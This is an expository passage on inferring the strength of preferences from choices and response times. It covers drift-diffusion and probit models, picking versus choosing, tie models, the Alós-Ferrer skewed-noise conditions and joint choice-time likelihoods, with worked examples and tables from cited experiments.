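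If much of Ben's minute and a half was decision time, he probably considered a lot of evidence before he chose A. His choice is more reliable than Ana's if he took longer because he is more cautious, and less reliable if he took longer because the summaries seemed more evenly matched to him. An analyst would need more answers from both of them to tell which.

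## 2000 to 2024: quick picks, careless answers and options that resist comparison

In the accumulation models, people compare the options until they have enough evidence to answer. But response time is a poor guide to preference strength when someone sees no point in comparing and answers a close pair in a second, or doesn't know how to weigh one option against the other and hesitates over a pair that isn't close.

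### Picking without comparing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser said that people choose among alternatives only when the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", a definition Sunstein quotes. When people have no such preferences, they can only pick.

Pettigrew explains in *Normal Rationality* that people can pick without a preference between options that differ, as long as they don't know what the differences are or don't care about them. People may also decide in advance how to pick, for example by always taking the left-hand can of soup. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser thought this refuted the theory that choices reveal preferences, because the shopper takes the left-hand can every time precisely out of indifference.

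People also pick when the stakes are high. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit defines picking by equally balanced reasons, not low stakes. A contestant who must open one of two identical doors, with a fortune behind one of them, has a lot at stake but can only pick.

### A thousand dollars for charity

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, had the same people both choose and pick. The analysis covers 18 people, who first rated 50 non-profit organisations from 1 to 7 by how much they would like to support each with a $1,000 donation. They then saw 360 pairs of organisations. In some blocks they chose which of the two should get $1,000, knowing that a lottery would turn one person's choice into a real donation. In the other blocks they just picked one, and both organisations stood to get $500 whichever key they pressed. In both kinds of block they were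 told to answer as soon as they had decided.

| What the answer decided | Difference in ratings | Mean response time | Answers favouring the higher-rated organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets $1,000 | 4 points or more | 2.13 s | 99% |
| Who gets $1,000 | 1 point | 2.52 s | 83% |
| Nothing | 4 points or more | 0.98 s | 54% |
| Nothing | 1 point | 1.00 s | 49% |

People were slower and less consistent on closer pairs when the answer mattered, as usual. When it didn't matter, they took about a second whatever the difference in ratings, and their answers had almost nothing to do with what they valued. They had still read the names, since people got only 7% of Maoz and colleagues' 36 surprise memory questions wrong. An attention check would therefore not have caught these arbitrary picks, though it might catch careless answers.

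With an unchanged barrier, the basic drift-diffusion model wrongly predicts that picks take longer than real choices, because answers should be slowest when the drift is zero. Maoz and colleagues fitted a model in which each option has its own count, and the first count to reach a threshold determines the answer. This threshold corresponds to the barrier. For the real choices, it was about three to four times the size of the noise parameter. For the picks, it was only about 1.3 times, so low that random fluctuations soon triggered an answer.

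A modest amount of picking is enough to hide the usual relation between closeness and response time. Suppose that people in this experiment deliberate over every clear pair but simply pick on some of the close ones. If they pick on 26% of the close pairs, their mean time on close pairs falls to 2.13 seconds, the same as on clear pairs. If they pick more often, they answer close pairs faster on average than clear ones.

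In most tasks, though, people aren't told in advance that a comparison is pointless. Ben would have to read both summaries before concluding that neither is better, so his pick could take as long as a hard judgment.

### When time costs money

Even when something is at stake, people whose time is valuable have reason to answer close pairs quickly, because a mistake there costs little. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij, in *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time*, weigh this argument against an opposing one. In their model, a person goes on thinking until

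utility difference × gain in accuracy from another second = value of that second elsewhere.

A smaller utility difference makes accuracy less important, which favours stopping early. But it also makes the better option harder to identify, so another second of thought may improve accuracy more than it would if the difference were large. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

The fixed-deadline formula, in which the chance of choosing the better option after time T is Φ(d√T), shows both effects. Suppose each unit of time reduces utility by 0.05 units, and the person knows the size of the difference but not which option is better. The table shows how long they should think to maximize their expected utility.

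| Utility difference | Best thinking time | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 67% |
| 1 | 2.05 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.32 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 99.9% |

This person answers very close pairs almost at once, spends longest on moderately difficult pairs, and answers clear pairs fairly quickly. A fast answer could therefore come from either a very close pair or a clear one. People who don't know how large the difference is have to think to find out, so they cannot save all of this time.

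Hausfeld and Resnjanskij tested the effect of charging for time on 112 students, who each made 180 choices between two gambles. A quarter of them could think for free for up to 15 seconds. The others started each choice with €3 in a "time account" and lost some of it for every second they took. The noise scale below comes from a probit likelihood in which utility differences run from −1 to 1.

| Cost per second | Mean response time | Noise scale |
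|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 s | 0.15 |
| 10 cents | 1.77 s | 0.24 |
| 30 cents | 1.70 s | 0.22 |
| 100 cents | 1.30 s | 0.28 |

For a typical pair, the chance of taking the worse gamble was 24% when time was free and 35% at the highest cost. Attitudes to risk didn't change consistently. An analyst who assumed that everyone had the noise scale of the unhurried group would conclude that the most hurried group's preferences were only about half as strong. (Each cost level was a single session of 28 people, so other differences between sessions may have contributed.)

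Close pairs still took longer in the data as a whole, so the difficulty of these choices slowed people down more than their unimportance sped them up. This may partly reflect the tendency Oud and coauthors observed for people to spend too long choosing between nearly equal options.

In the same data, a simple comparison of fast and slow answers is misleading. Each extra second was associated with a 1.4-point drop in the percentage of better choices, but the association disappeared once Hausfeld and Resnjanskij controlled for closeness. When they used only the differences in time caused by the costs, they found that more time strongly reduced errors.

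### Letting the noise depend on the time

In an ordinary survey, the analyst doesn't know who is in a hurry, but response times may give some indication. Marketing researchers put this idea into a likelihood using conjoint choice experiments. Haaijer and Wedel, in *Conjoint Choice Experiments*, describe these as repeated choices among product profiles that the researcher builds from attributes.

Haaijer, Kamakura and Wedel (2000), in *Response latencies in the analysis of conjoint choice experiments*, used filtered response times to scale the covariance matrix of a probit model. That matrix contains the variances of the options' momentary values and the covariances between them. With two options, scaling it amounts to replacing the fixed noise scale s with one that depends on the response time t:

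P(A over B, given t) = Φ(d/s(t)).

A simple version is

s(t) = s₁ × t^γ,

where s₁ is the noise scale for an answer that takes one unit of time. The analyst estimates γ together with the utilities, by maximizing the product of these probabilities over all the answers. If γ is 0, this is the ordinary probit likelihood. If γ is negative, fast answers are noisier, and if it is positive, slow ones are. At γ = −0.5, for example, a two-second answer has twice the noise scale of an eight-second one. Someone who would choose A 84% of the time in eight seconds would choose it 69% of the time in two. The Bradley-Terry version has the logistic function in place of Φ.

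The time-scaled model fitted the choices better and predicted held-out choices better, even when Haaijer and colleagues didn't use the response times for those held-out choices. Timing must therefore have improved the estimates of what people valued, probably because the model gives noisy answers less weight. For a close pair, an answer with twice the noise scale carries about a quarter as much information about d.

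A better fit alone doesn't show whether fast answers were noisier, because γ can have either sign. We can work out what the drift-diffusion model predicts from its noise scale, which is 1/(2a) for a barrier of a.

| Why the times differ | Predicted γ |
|---|---|
| The investigator sets different deadlines | −0.5 |
| Some people have higher barriers than others, and the pairs are close | about −0.5, using each person's mean time |
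| One person answers the same pair repeatedly, with a fixed barrier | 0 |
| One person's barrier falls in proportion to 1/t | 1 |

Fast answers are noisier when people are hurrying, as in the experiment that penalized each second. But within one person's answers, the slow ones may be noisier, as the reversals in Konovalov and Krajbich's data suggest. A survey analysis that uses one γ for everyone mixes these effects, so the sign of γ could change with the sample.

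Later studies used response time more flexibly. Rose and Black's *Means matter, but variance matter too* linked it to how widely people's tastes vary. If hurried respondents seem to disagree more about the importance of price, their tastes may really vary more, or they may be answering more erratically. Hess and Train described this ambiguity between taste and noise.

Campbell, Mørkbak and Olsen (2017), in *Response time in online stated choice experiments*, studied the preferences of German anglers. They sorted respondents into classes with different tastes and amounts of noise, and explored how class membership varied with response time. This avoids treating everyone who answers faster than some cutoff as careless. A cutoff is hard to justify because a quick respondent may be practised and a slow one may have been interrupted.

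Careless answers need a further change to the likelihood, because they don't depend on the options at all. If q(t) is the chance that an answer taking time t is a careless coin flip, then

P(A over B, given t) = (1 − q(t)) × Φ(d/s) + q(t)/2.

An investigator can tell careless answers from a larger noise scale by including some pairs with an obvious answer and seeing whether the share choosing it levels off below 100%. If a fifth of answers are careless, the share choosing A cannot rise above 90%, however much better A is. If the noise scale doubles instead, a person for whom d was four times the original scale still chooses A 98% of the time.

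### Two good options, or two bad ones

Even when people do compare the options, they can take longer over one pair than over another that is equally close. In *Response time patterns in a stated choice experiment*, Börjesson and Fosgerau timed choices between trips that differed in travel time and cost. Response times differed strongly between gains and losses, and followed different patterns for travel time and money. An analyst who attributed all these differences to closeness would misjudge how strongly people preferred one trip to the other.

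People also tend to choose faster between two options they like a lot than between two they like only a little, even if the utility difference is the same. In *High-value decisions are fast and accurate*, Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022) mostly found that choices between high-value options were more accurate as well as faster, which points to a stronger drift. Another possible explanation for the speed is that people are less careful when they can't go far wrong, but that lower barrier would also make them less accurate. People became more cautious when the experimenters warned them that a high-value choice was coming.

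The attentional model from the food experiments, which discounts the food the person isn't looking at, could explain the speed. With θ at 0.3 as before, the drift towards the food in view is 0.7 if both foods are rated 1 and 2.1 if both are rated 3. With a barrier of 1, someone who looked at only one food throughout would take 0.86 units of time on average in the first case and 0.46 in the second, although the utility difference is zero in both. In practice people look back and forth between the foods, which shrinks the effect.

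The goal of the choice matters too. When Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) asked people to choose the worst item in a set instead of the best, high overall value slowed them down. So if Ana chooses quickly between two excellent summaries and slowly between two poor ones, she may prefer her chosen summary equally strongly in both pairs. An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing response times only across pairs with similar overall value.

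### Options that resist comparison

Some choices are hard because the options are good in different ways. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, distinguishes such clashes of values from complexity. She argues that rational choice theory excludes them, because if the aim is to maximize a single value, the only possible difficulty is calculating it. The drift-diffusion model has the same limitation, because it assigns every pair a utility difference, even if that difference is hard to detect.

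One example in *Opting* is a young person who could become either a concert pianist or a mathematician and cannot decide between them. Suppose someone offers a slightly higher salary for the career as a pianist. If the two careers had been exactly equal in value, the extra money should settle the matter. If the person certainly prefers the higher pianist's salary to the lower one, but still has no preference between the better-paid career as a pianist and the one as a mathematician, the original careers were not equal in value.

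The small-improvement argument concerns two options, A and B, neither of which is better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly improved version of A, called A+, would be better than B. When A+ isn't better than B, some philosophers conclude that A and B are incomparable. Ruth Chang argues instead that they are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

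An improvement used to test for incomparability must be large enough to notice. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, recount an example from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who imagined a long row of coffee cups, each with one gram more sugar than the last. A person may be unable to taste the difference between neighbouring cups but clearly prefer the first to the last, or the reverse. Adding one gram to a cup would therefore not show whether two options are incomparable.

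Choice noise causes a less obvious problem. In Thurstone's general model, the noise scale for a pair is

s = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B),

where ρ is the correlation between the two momentary values. Suppose the momentary value of each career has a standard deviation of 5, and the higher salary adds 0.5. The two versions of the pianist's career rise and fall together almost perfectly, because they differ only in salary. With a correlation of 0.999 between them, the person takes the better-paid version 99% of the time. If the mathematician's career varies independently, however, the person chooses the better-paid pianist over the mathematician only 53% of the time. This looks like incomparability, yet the person in the model has a definite average utility for every option.

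An investigator could raise the pianist's salary in steps. If noise is responsible, the share choosing the pianist should rise smoothly with each step. Someone who cannot compare the careers might show no change over a wide range of salaries. But this test requires many answers, and the person would have to keep picking in the same way throughout that range.

Stone's *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (2014) lists picking, randomizing, deferring and judging as ways to answer when reasons don't single out an option. How long people take depends partly on which of these they use and how long they search for a reason first. A slow answer about the two careers could reflect a failed attempt to compare them, so it would be wrong to infer that their utilities are nearly equal.

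Forcing an answer may also add noise. Duffy and Smith cite an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues in which people chose among real goods more consistently when they could defer a choice. They also cite Agranov and Ortoleva, who let people randomize between a sure payment and each of a series of gambles. Expected utility theory predicts that a person will want to randomize for at most one gamble in a series, but more than 70% of people randomized for two or more. That could mean that people were indifferent over a range of gambles, or that they had trouble comparing them.

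### Likelihoods with a tie

If people can answer "no preference", the likelihood needs a third probability. Rao and Kupper (1967) turned the indifference point into a zone. With the noise scale set to 1, their extension of the Bradley-Terry model is

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d − w))),

P(B) = 1/(1 + exp(d + w)),

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B),

where w is half the width of the zone. A person reports a tie whenever the momentary difference between the options lies between −w and w.

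Davidson (1970) instead gave a tie its own weight, ν:

P(tie) = ν/(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν).

The weights for A and B are exp(d/2) and exp(−d/2), and the probability of each answer is its weight divided by the total. The odds of A against B are still exp(d) to 1, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. In both models, ties are most common at d = 0, but they become rare more slowly in Davidson's as d moves away from 0.

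Duffy and Smith showed 113 people pairs of lines, one 240 pixels long and the other 1 to 30 pixels shorter. Participants knew that one line was always longer and that they could earn more by choosing it. They judged each of 12 pairs ten times, five with a forced choice and five with a third button available that told the computer to flip a coin for them.

For the last two columns below, we set each model's tie parameter to match the closest pair (w = 0.38 and ν = 0.46), then chose d for each pair to match the observed ratio of "longer" to "shorter" answers.

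| Difference | Correct when forced | Pressed the third button | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 49.7% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| 7 pixels | 74.2% | 15.0% | 14.2% | 15.9% |
| 15 pixels | 91.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 10.3% |
| 20 pixels | 96.5% | 6.0% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| 30 pixels | 98.6% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 4.5% |

Davidson's formula comes closer at 15 and 20 pixels but predicts too many ties at 30. But these answers are pooled across 113 people, 21 of whom never pressed the button. Even if each person followed the Rao-Kupper model with a different zone width, the pooled figures would show more ties on the clearer pairs than a single width predicts.

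On the closest pair, people did no better than chance when forced to choose, yet they pressed the "no preference" button less than a fifth of the time. Fifty-five people never pressed it for that pair, and only one pressed it all five times. A definite answer is therefore weak evidence that someone can tell two options apart, and a single "no preference" doesn't mean the person will give that answer again.

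How often people press the button also depends on more than how close they find the options. More risk-averse people pressed it more often, as did people who thought the coin flip tended to favour others. If Ana presses it more often than Ben, she may just be more comfortable leaving the matter to chance.

People took longer to press the button than to choose the wrong line, and they looked back and forth between the lines more. In the charity experiment, by contrast, people who had nothing to decide answered in about a second. They knew before they saw the names that their answer wouldn't matter. But the people judging lines could earn money by finding a difference, and they seem to have given up only after looking for one.

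## 2017 to 2021: recovering preferences without assuming the shape of the noise

The probit and Bradley-Terry formulas both assume that choice noise is symmetric, so that it pushes a person towards A as often and as far as towards B. Suppose instead that Ana sees A as better by 1 unit of utility on 60% of occasions and as worse by 3 units on the other 40%. She chooses A 60% of the time, but her average utility difference is

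0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6,

so on average she values B more. An analyst who fits either formula would conclude that she prefers A.

Noise can easily be skewed in this way. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of someone whose taste for risk varies from day to day and who must choose between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. This person takes the gamble on only 40% of days. But the gamble's advantage on those days can be as large as 2.3, on a scale where the sure payment is worth 1, and its disadvantage on other days is never more than 0.83. The gamble therefore has a slightly higher utility on average.

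An analyst who assumes nothing about the noise can never tell from choices alone which option has the higher average utility. Even someone who chooses A 99% of the time could value B more on average, if A's utility is higher by 1 on those occasions and lower by 100 on the rest.

### Times that fit a utility function

Echenique and Saito (2017), in *Response Time and Utility*, studied a simpler case without noise, in which a person always gives the same answer to a given pair and takes the same time to give it. They asked when such data are consistent with people answering faster when the utility difference is larger. For example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C must choose A over C faster than they made either of those choices, because the utility difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences.

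Times can be inconsistent with any set of utilities even when the choices are not. Suppose Ana compares four summaries and gives these answers:

| Choice | Time |
|---|---|
| A over C | 1 s |
| B over D | 1.5 s |
| A over D | 2 s |
| B over C | 3 s |

Her choices make sense if A and B are both better than C and D. But if faster answers meant larger differences, A − C would be larger than A − D, and B − D would be larger than B − C. Then (A − C) + (B − D) would be larger than (A − D) + (B − C), which is impossible because both sums equal A + B − C − D.

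Echenique and Saito turn this kind of matching into a general test for a finite set of answers. They also give a reversed version for people who answer close pairs faster. Ana's four response times fail that version too.

As Echenique and Saito acknowledge, real choices and response times are noisy, so an analyst who applied the test to single answers would often reject a sound utility function.

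### Counting who is ahead

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer added noise to the problem in a paper they circulated in 2018 and published in 2021. In their model, the person sees a momentary difference between A and B that varies from one occasion to the next and averages to the utility difference d. The person chooses A if the momentary difference is positive and B if it is negative, and answers faster when it is larger in either direction. The analyst doesn't need to know how much faster, only that the same rule connects size and time for both options.

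In this model, a fast choice of A means that A seemed much better to Ana at that moment, whereas in the basic drift-diffusion model her fast and slow answers to the same pair differ only because of chance in the evidence. The two models are more similar if barriers fall over time, because people who stop early then have a larger lead in the evidence. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that this lead can serve as the momentary difference.

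Let p be the share of answers that are A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of the A choices and of the B choices that the person has made by time t. If

p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t) at every time t,

then A has at least as high an average utility as B, whatever the shape of the noise. In other words, if we sort all the answers by speed and count from the fastest, B must never be ahead. If A is also strictly ahead at some point, its average utility is strictly higher.

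We can see why by pairing the answers. Suppose Ana chooses A 60 times and B 40 times, and B is never ahead as we count her answers from fastest to slowest. We pair her fastest B choice with her fastest A choice, her second-fastest B choice with her second-fastest A choice, and so on. In each pair the A choice is at least as fast, so the momentary difference in favour of A was at least as large as the one in favour of B. If we count differences in favour of B as negative, each pair adds up to zero or more. The differences for the 20 remaining A choices are all positive, so the total favours A.

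In the opening example, suppose that Ana takes 6 seconds when the difference is 1 and 2 seconds when it is 3. After 2 seconds B leads by 40 to 0, so the condition for A fails. The condition for B also fails, because A finishes ahead by 60 to 40. The analyst can draw no conclusion, although B has the higher average utility. This caution is justified, because the times show that the differences in favour of B were larger but not how much larger. If they were 1.2 instead of 3, the average would be 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.12, in favour of A.

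The next table shows two less extreme cases. In both, Ana chooses A 60 times out of 100, and her response times for those choices are the same in one case as in the other.

| Answered within | A choices | B choices, first case | B choices, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 15 | 12 | 20 |
| 4 s | 35 | 28 | 32 |
| 8 s | 55 | 38 | 39 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 40 |

If the counts between these times follow the same pattern, the first case shows that A has the higher average utility. This holds even though Ana tends to choose B faster than A, making 70% of her B choices within 4 seconds, compared with 58% of her A choices. In the second case, B is ahead after 2 seconds, so the counts don't settle which option has the higher average utility.

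The more often someone chooses A over B, the faster their B choices can be while still letting us conclude that they prefer A. If they choose each equally often, their B choices must be slower than their A choices across the whole distribution of response times. Response times can then reveal a preference where the choices alone suggest indifference.

Response times may also help when someone usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Skewed noise can produce such a cycle, though symmetric noise cannot. At most two of the three majority choices can then reflect a strict preference, and the response times may show which one is misleading.

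#### What the usual models predict

An analyst who accepts the probit or Bradley-Terry formula loses little by using this condition. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the better option always satisfies it if the noise is symmetric and larger momentary differences give faster answers. The better option also satisfies it in a drift-diffusion model with fixed or falling barriers. The result still holds when response times vary randomly, provided that the variation is unrelated to the choice and multiplies every response time in the same way on average.

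However, these proofs apply to the true distributions, not to a limited sample of answers. Suppose Ana chooses A with a probability of 60%, and her speed is unrelated to which option she chooses, as in the basic drift-diffusion model. In about two out of three sets of 100 answers, B will be ahead at some point by chance, usually among the first few answers. If the probability is 80%, this happens in about one set in four. An analyst therefore has to smooth the distributions or use a statistical test instead of rejecting A as soon as B leads.

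### What symmetry adds

If the noise is symmetric, the option a person chooses more often has the higher average utility, so the analyst doesn't need response times to identify it. But response times can help to compare pairs. For example, if Ana usually chooses A over C and B over C but has never compared A with B, they can help the analyst work out whether A or B has the larger utility advantage over C.

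Mean response times are not a safe guide, because they also depend on how variable the momentary differences are. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, use a particular percentile instead. With 100 answers to each pair, it amounts to this:

1. Find the time of the 50th-fastest A choice in the comparison with C.
2. Find the time of the 50th-fastest B choice in the comparison with C.
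3. Whichever time is shorter belongs to the better option.

This works because half of all momentary differences lie above the average when the noise is symmetric. The 50 fastest A choices are the ones with the largest differences in favour of A, so at the 50th the momentary difference equals the average. (The 2018 version of the theorem uses the point at which it is twice the average, which ranks the options in the same way.)

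The comparison lets the analyst tell a small difference from large noise, which choices alone cannot do. Suppose d = 1 and the noise scale is 1 for A against C, while d = 3 and the noise scale is 3 for B against C. Ana chooses C 16% of the time in either case. But her 50th-fastest choice of B, which corresponds to a difference of 3, comes sooner than her 50th-fastest choice of A, which corresponds to a difference of 1. The analyst can conclude that B is better than A, but not by how much.

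This depends on assuming that a momentary difference of a given size leads to the same response time in every pair. If B's text is longer than A's, the extra reading time could reverse the result. Comparing Ana with Ben requires the same assumption across two people, which is harder to defend.

### Noise of the same shape for every pair

Probit and Bradley-Terry models usually make the stronger assumption that the noise has the same shape and scale for every pair and only its average changes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, under this assumption, response times predict the actual probability of a choice the person has never faced, even if the analyst doesn't know the shape of the noise.

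Suppose Ana chooses A over C 90 times out of 100 and B over C 70 times out of 100. Her 50th-fastest choice of B takes 5 seconds, so a 5-second answer means that the chosen option's momentary lead equals B's average lead over C. We then count how often she chose A over C within 5 seconds, because A's momentary lead over C was larger than B's average lead on those occasions. If she did so in 78 of the 100 choices between A and C, the predicted chance that she chooses A over B is 78%.

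The probit formula also predicts 78% from the choice shares of 90% and 70% alone, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts 79%, so a count of 78 would fit either formula. If the count were 70, and chance could not explain the gap, the noise would have neither shape, or the times would not reflect the momentary differences as the theorem requires.

### Predicting snacks and gambles

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer tested these results on the food choices that Clithero had collected. According to Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, the symmetric-noise method correctly predicted 80.7% of choices between snacks that it had not used for estimation. Its predicted probabilities were less impressive, missing the observed shares by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for Clithero's own drift-diffusion model. Always predicting 50% would miss by 25 points if the true shares were spread evenly between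 0% and 100%.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then turned to gambles, using data from two existing experiments. In the first, 60 people answered each of 20 pairs 48 times. In the second, 30 people answered each of 10 pairs 20 times while in a brain scanner. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani chose one gamble as the reference, like C in the examples above, and used only the choices that involved it to predict all the others. In the second experiment, they repeated this with each of the five gambles as the reference and averaged the results.

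For comparison, they fitted four standard models to the same choices. Each model assumes a formula for how people value money and a shape for the noise, and none uses response times.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly, with times | 76% | 72% |
| Choices predicted correctly, four standard models | 55% to 60% | 51% to 59% |
| Average error in predicted shares, with times | 21 points | 26 points |
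| Average error in predicted shares, best standard model | 14 points | 19 points |
| Average error in predicted shares, worst standard model | 38 points | 40 points |

The method that used response times was far better at predicting which gamble people would take. Even a perfect ranking can't be expected to predict every choice, because noise sometimes leads people to take the gamble they usually reject. Accuracy also varied considerably from person to person, ranging from 33% to 100% in the second experiment.

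But the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of response times. The standard models describe a person's attitude to risk with a formula that has a single main parameter, while the method that uses response times can rank the gambles in any order. Part of its advantage may come from that flexibility. It would be more informative to compare it with a ranking of the gambles by how often people chose them over the reference, which is just as flexible but doesn't use response times.

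The advantage disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani added the assumption of equal noise for every pair and predicted choice shares. In both experiments, at least one standard model had a smaller average error, though in the second the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. But the best and worst standard models in the first experiment swapped places in the second, so choosing one in advance would have been a considerable risk.

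### One answer from each of many people

Few surveys can ask anyone the same question 20 times. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) apply the same reasoning to a group in which each person answers once. The utility differences of many people replace the momentary differences of one person, and the average of those utility differences is the group's preference. They also derive a condition for one group to prefer an option more strongly than another group does, and statistical tests for both this condition and the one for a single group's preference.

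The first survey used questions for which the right answer, or at least the likely direction of preference, was clear in advance. People judged which of two lines was longer, for example, or chose between charities that the investigators had already ranked. The method recovered the expected preferences. The second survey, of a representative sample of the British population, covered inequality, gender discrimination and environmental policy. For almost 40% of the questions, the method contradicted a statistically significant result based on choice shares alone.

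Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suspect that in several of these cases people gave the socially acceptable answer instead of their own. For instance, some women who oppose gender quotas may feel obliged to say they support them. If they hesitate before answering, their answers count as weak support. But someone who has learned to give the acceptable answer may give it quickly, and the second survey had no independent measure of what people really thought.

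Differences in speed between groups could also produce a contradiction. If older people answer more slowly than younger ones, their preferences will look weaker even if they are equally strong. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani made no adjustment for age or for each person's usual speed, so that nobody could accuse them of tailoring the method to each question, but they advise other researchers to make such adjustments.

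*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) works out in general what an analyst can learn under different assumptions about how the size of a difference affects response time. If the analyst knows the relation exactly, the choices and times reveal the whole distribution of differences. If the analyst knows only that larger differences give faster answers, and that the relation is the same for both options, the data can still show that the average difference favours A. If the relation may differ between the options, as it might when one is the default, the data can no longer show this.

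When a policy or a price changes slightly, the people most likely to change their answer are those who were already nearly indifferent. Benkert and colleagues therefore used response times from before a change to predict which subgroups would respond to it more strongly. They report that their predictions were right in the overwhelming majority of comparisons between subgroups. This is better evidence than agreement with a fitted utility, because it tests the predictions against what people did afterwards. It shows that slow answers can indicate how many people in a group are nearly indifferent, but not that any particular slow person is.

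### Averages, majorities and quick answers

Skewed noise is a problem only if we define a preference by average utility. We could instead say that Ana prefers A if A seems better to her on most occasions. We could then identify her preference from her choice share, without response times, whatever the shape of the noise.

The appropriate definition depends on the purpose. To predict what Ana will choose tomorrow, the analyst needs only the share. To decide which summary would serve her better over many occasions, the analyst must also consider that B is much better on the occasions when it is better. For a group, the choice between definitions is political. If 60 people slightly prefer one policy and 40 strongly prefer the other, a vote and an average of utilities give opposite results, and neither is a mistake. The average requires one person's unit of utility to be comparable with another's,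 which cannot be established from choices and response times.

A more practical weakness is that the theorems fail if people answer near-equal pairs quickly. Suppose A is always on the left, and Ana clicks on the left within a second whenever the two summaries seem about equally good. She does this in 60 of 100 trials, where A is better by only 0.1. In the other 40, B is better by 3, and she chooses it after thinking for 5 seconds. A leads the count from beginning to end, so the condition implies that A is better, but her average utility difference (A minus B) is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 3 = −1.14.

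Careless answers do less harm if they are split equally between the two options, because on average they leave the lead in the count unchanged. They still distort the percentiles the analyst needs to compare pairs, because a careless click looks like a very strong preference.

Someone who fits a probit or Bradley-Terry model can use the count to check the direction of a preference. If A leads throughout by more than chance would explain, the conclusion that A is better on average does not depend on the model's curve, although it still depends on larger differences producing faster answers. If neither option leads throughout, and chance is again an unlikely explanation, either the noise is skewed or speed does not track the momentary difference. The fitted size of a preference needs more support because it also depends on the noise being the same for every pair.

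These checks require more than one answer per pair, and most reward-model data has only one. To use response times with such data, an analyst has to pool answers across pairs or people, or assume a specific formula relating utility to response time.

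## 2024 to 2025: putting response time into the likelihood

The drift-diffusion model gives the joint likelihood of a choice and its response time. Fitting the model used to require slow computation or treating each pair separately. In 2024 and 2025, several groups found faster ways to fit it to many pairs at once, which was possible because the part of the likelihood that depends on the preference is very simple.

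### The likelihood of a choice and its time

Let c be 1 if the person chooses A and −1 if they choose B, and let t be the decision time, which is the response time minus the non-decision time. As before, v is the drift, which represents the utility difference, and the barriers are at +a and −a.

Divide the decision into very short steps of length h. In each step the evidence moves by a normally distributed amount with variance h. The mean is vh, or zero if there is no drift. For a movement of size x, the density with drift is exp(vx − v²h/2) times the density without it. Multiplying these factors over all the steps adds up their exponents. The movements sum to ac, because the evidence ends at one of the barriers, and the step lengths sum to t. Therefore

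likelihood of c and t = k(t) × exp(acv − v²t/2).

The factor k(t) is half the density of the decision time for someone who is exactly indifferent. Although k(t) is an infinite series, it doesn't contain v, so an analyst who knows the barrier and the non-decision time never has to calculate it.

An analyst who discards the time has only the Bradley-Terry term, 1/(1 + exp(−2acv)), which keeps rising as v moves towards the chosen option. That is why the best-fitting utility difference for a single untimed answer was infinite. The joint likelihood has a peak. Its exponent is quadratic in v, and apart from a constant it equals

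−t(v − ac/t)²/2.

A timed answer therefore works like a measurement of v with value ac/t and standard error 1/√t. With a barrier of 1, a choice of A after 0.3 units of time gives a value of 3.3 with a standard error of 1.8, and a choice of A after 3 units gives 0.33 with a standard error of 0.58.

For several answers to the same pair, the exponents add up again, and the best-fitting drift is

v = a × (sum of the choices c)/(sum of the decision times t).

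If Ana chooses A nine times and B once in a total of 8 units of time, the choices sum to 8 and the estimate is 8/8 = 1. If she chooses A all ten times in 3.3 units, the estimate is 10/3.3, or about 3, whereas the estimate from choices alone would again be infinite.

The formula gives a finite but unreliable estimate from one answer. With a barrier of 1, single readings from a person who is exactly indifferent have an average size of 1.8, because a quick answer gives a very large reading. For someone with a true drift of 2, the average size is 3.0. An analyst with one answer per pair has to combine it with other information.

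### What one answer changes

Suppose that, before seeing Ana's answer, the analyst expects v to vary normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying this prior by the joint likelihood with a barrier of 1 gives another normal distribution:

mean = c/(1 + t), standard deviation = 1/√(1 + t).

Fudenberg and colleagues derived this formula for a chooser who is still weighing the evidence. When the chooser answers, the evidence is exactly at the barrier, so an analyst who knows the barrier knows as much about the pair as the chooser does.

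The table applies the formula to a fast and a slow choice of A. If an exactly indifferent person takes 4 seconds on average to decide, the two choices take 1.2 and 12 seconds. The last column gives the chance that v lies between −0.25 and 0.25, where the person chooses the better option at most 62% of the time.

| What the analyst knows | Mean of v | Standard deviation | Chance that A is better | Chance of near-indifference |
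|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| A, time unknown | 0.61 | 0.80 | 78% | 20% |
| A after 0.3 units | 0.77 | 0.88 | 81% | 15% |
| A after 3 units | 0.25 | 0.50 | 69% | 34% |

If the choice model and the prior both treat the two options symmetrically, an untimed choice does not change the probability of near-indifference. The choice only moves probability between v and −v, which are equally close to indifference.

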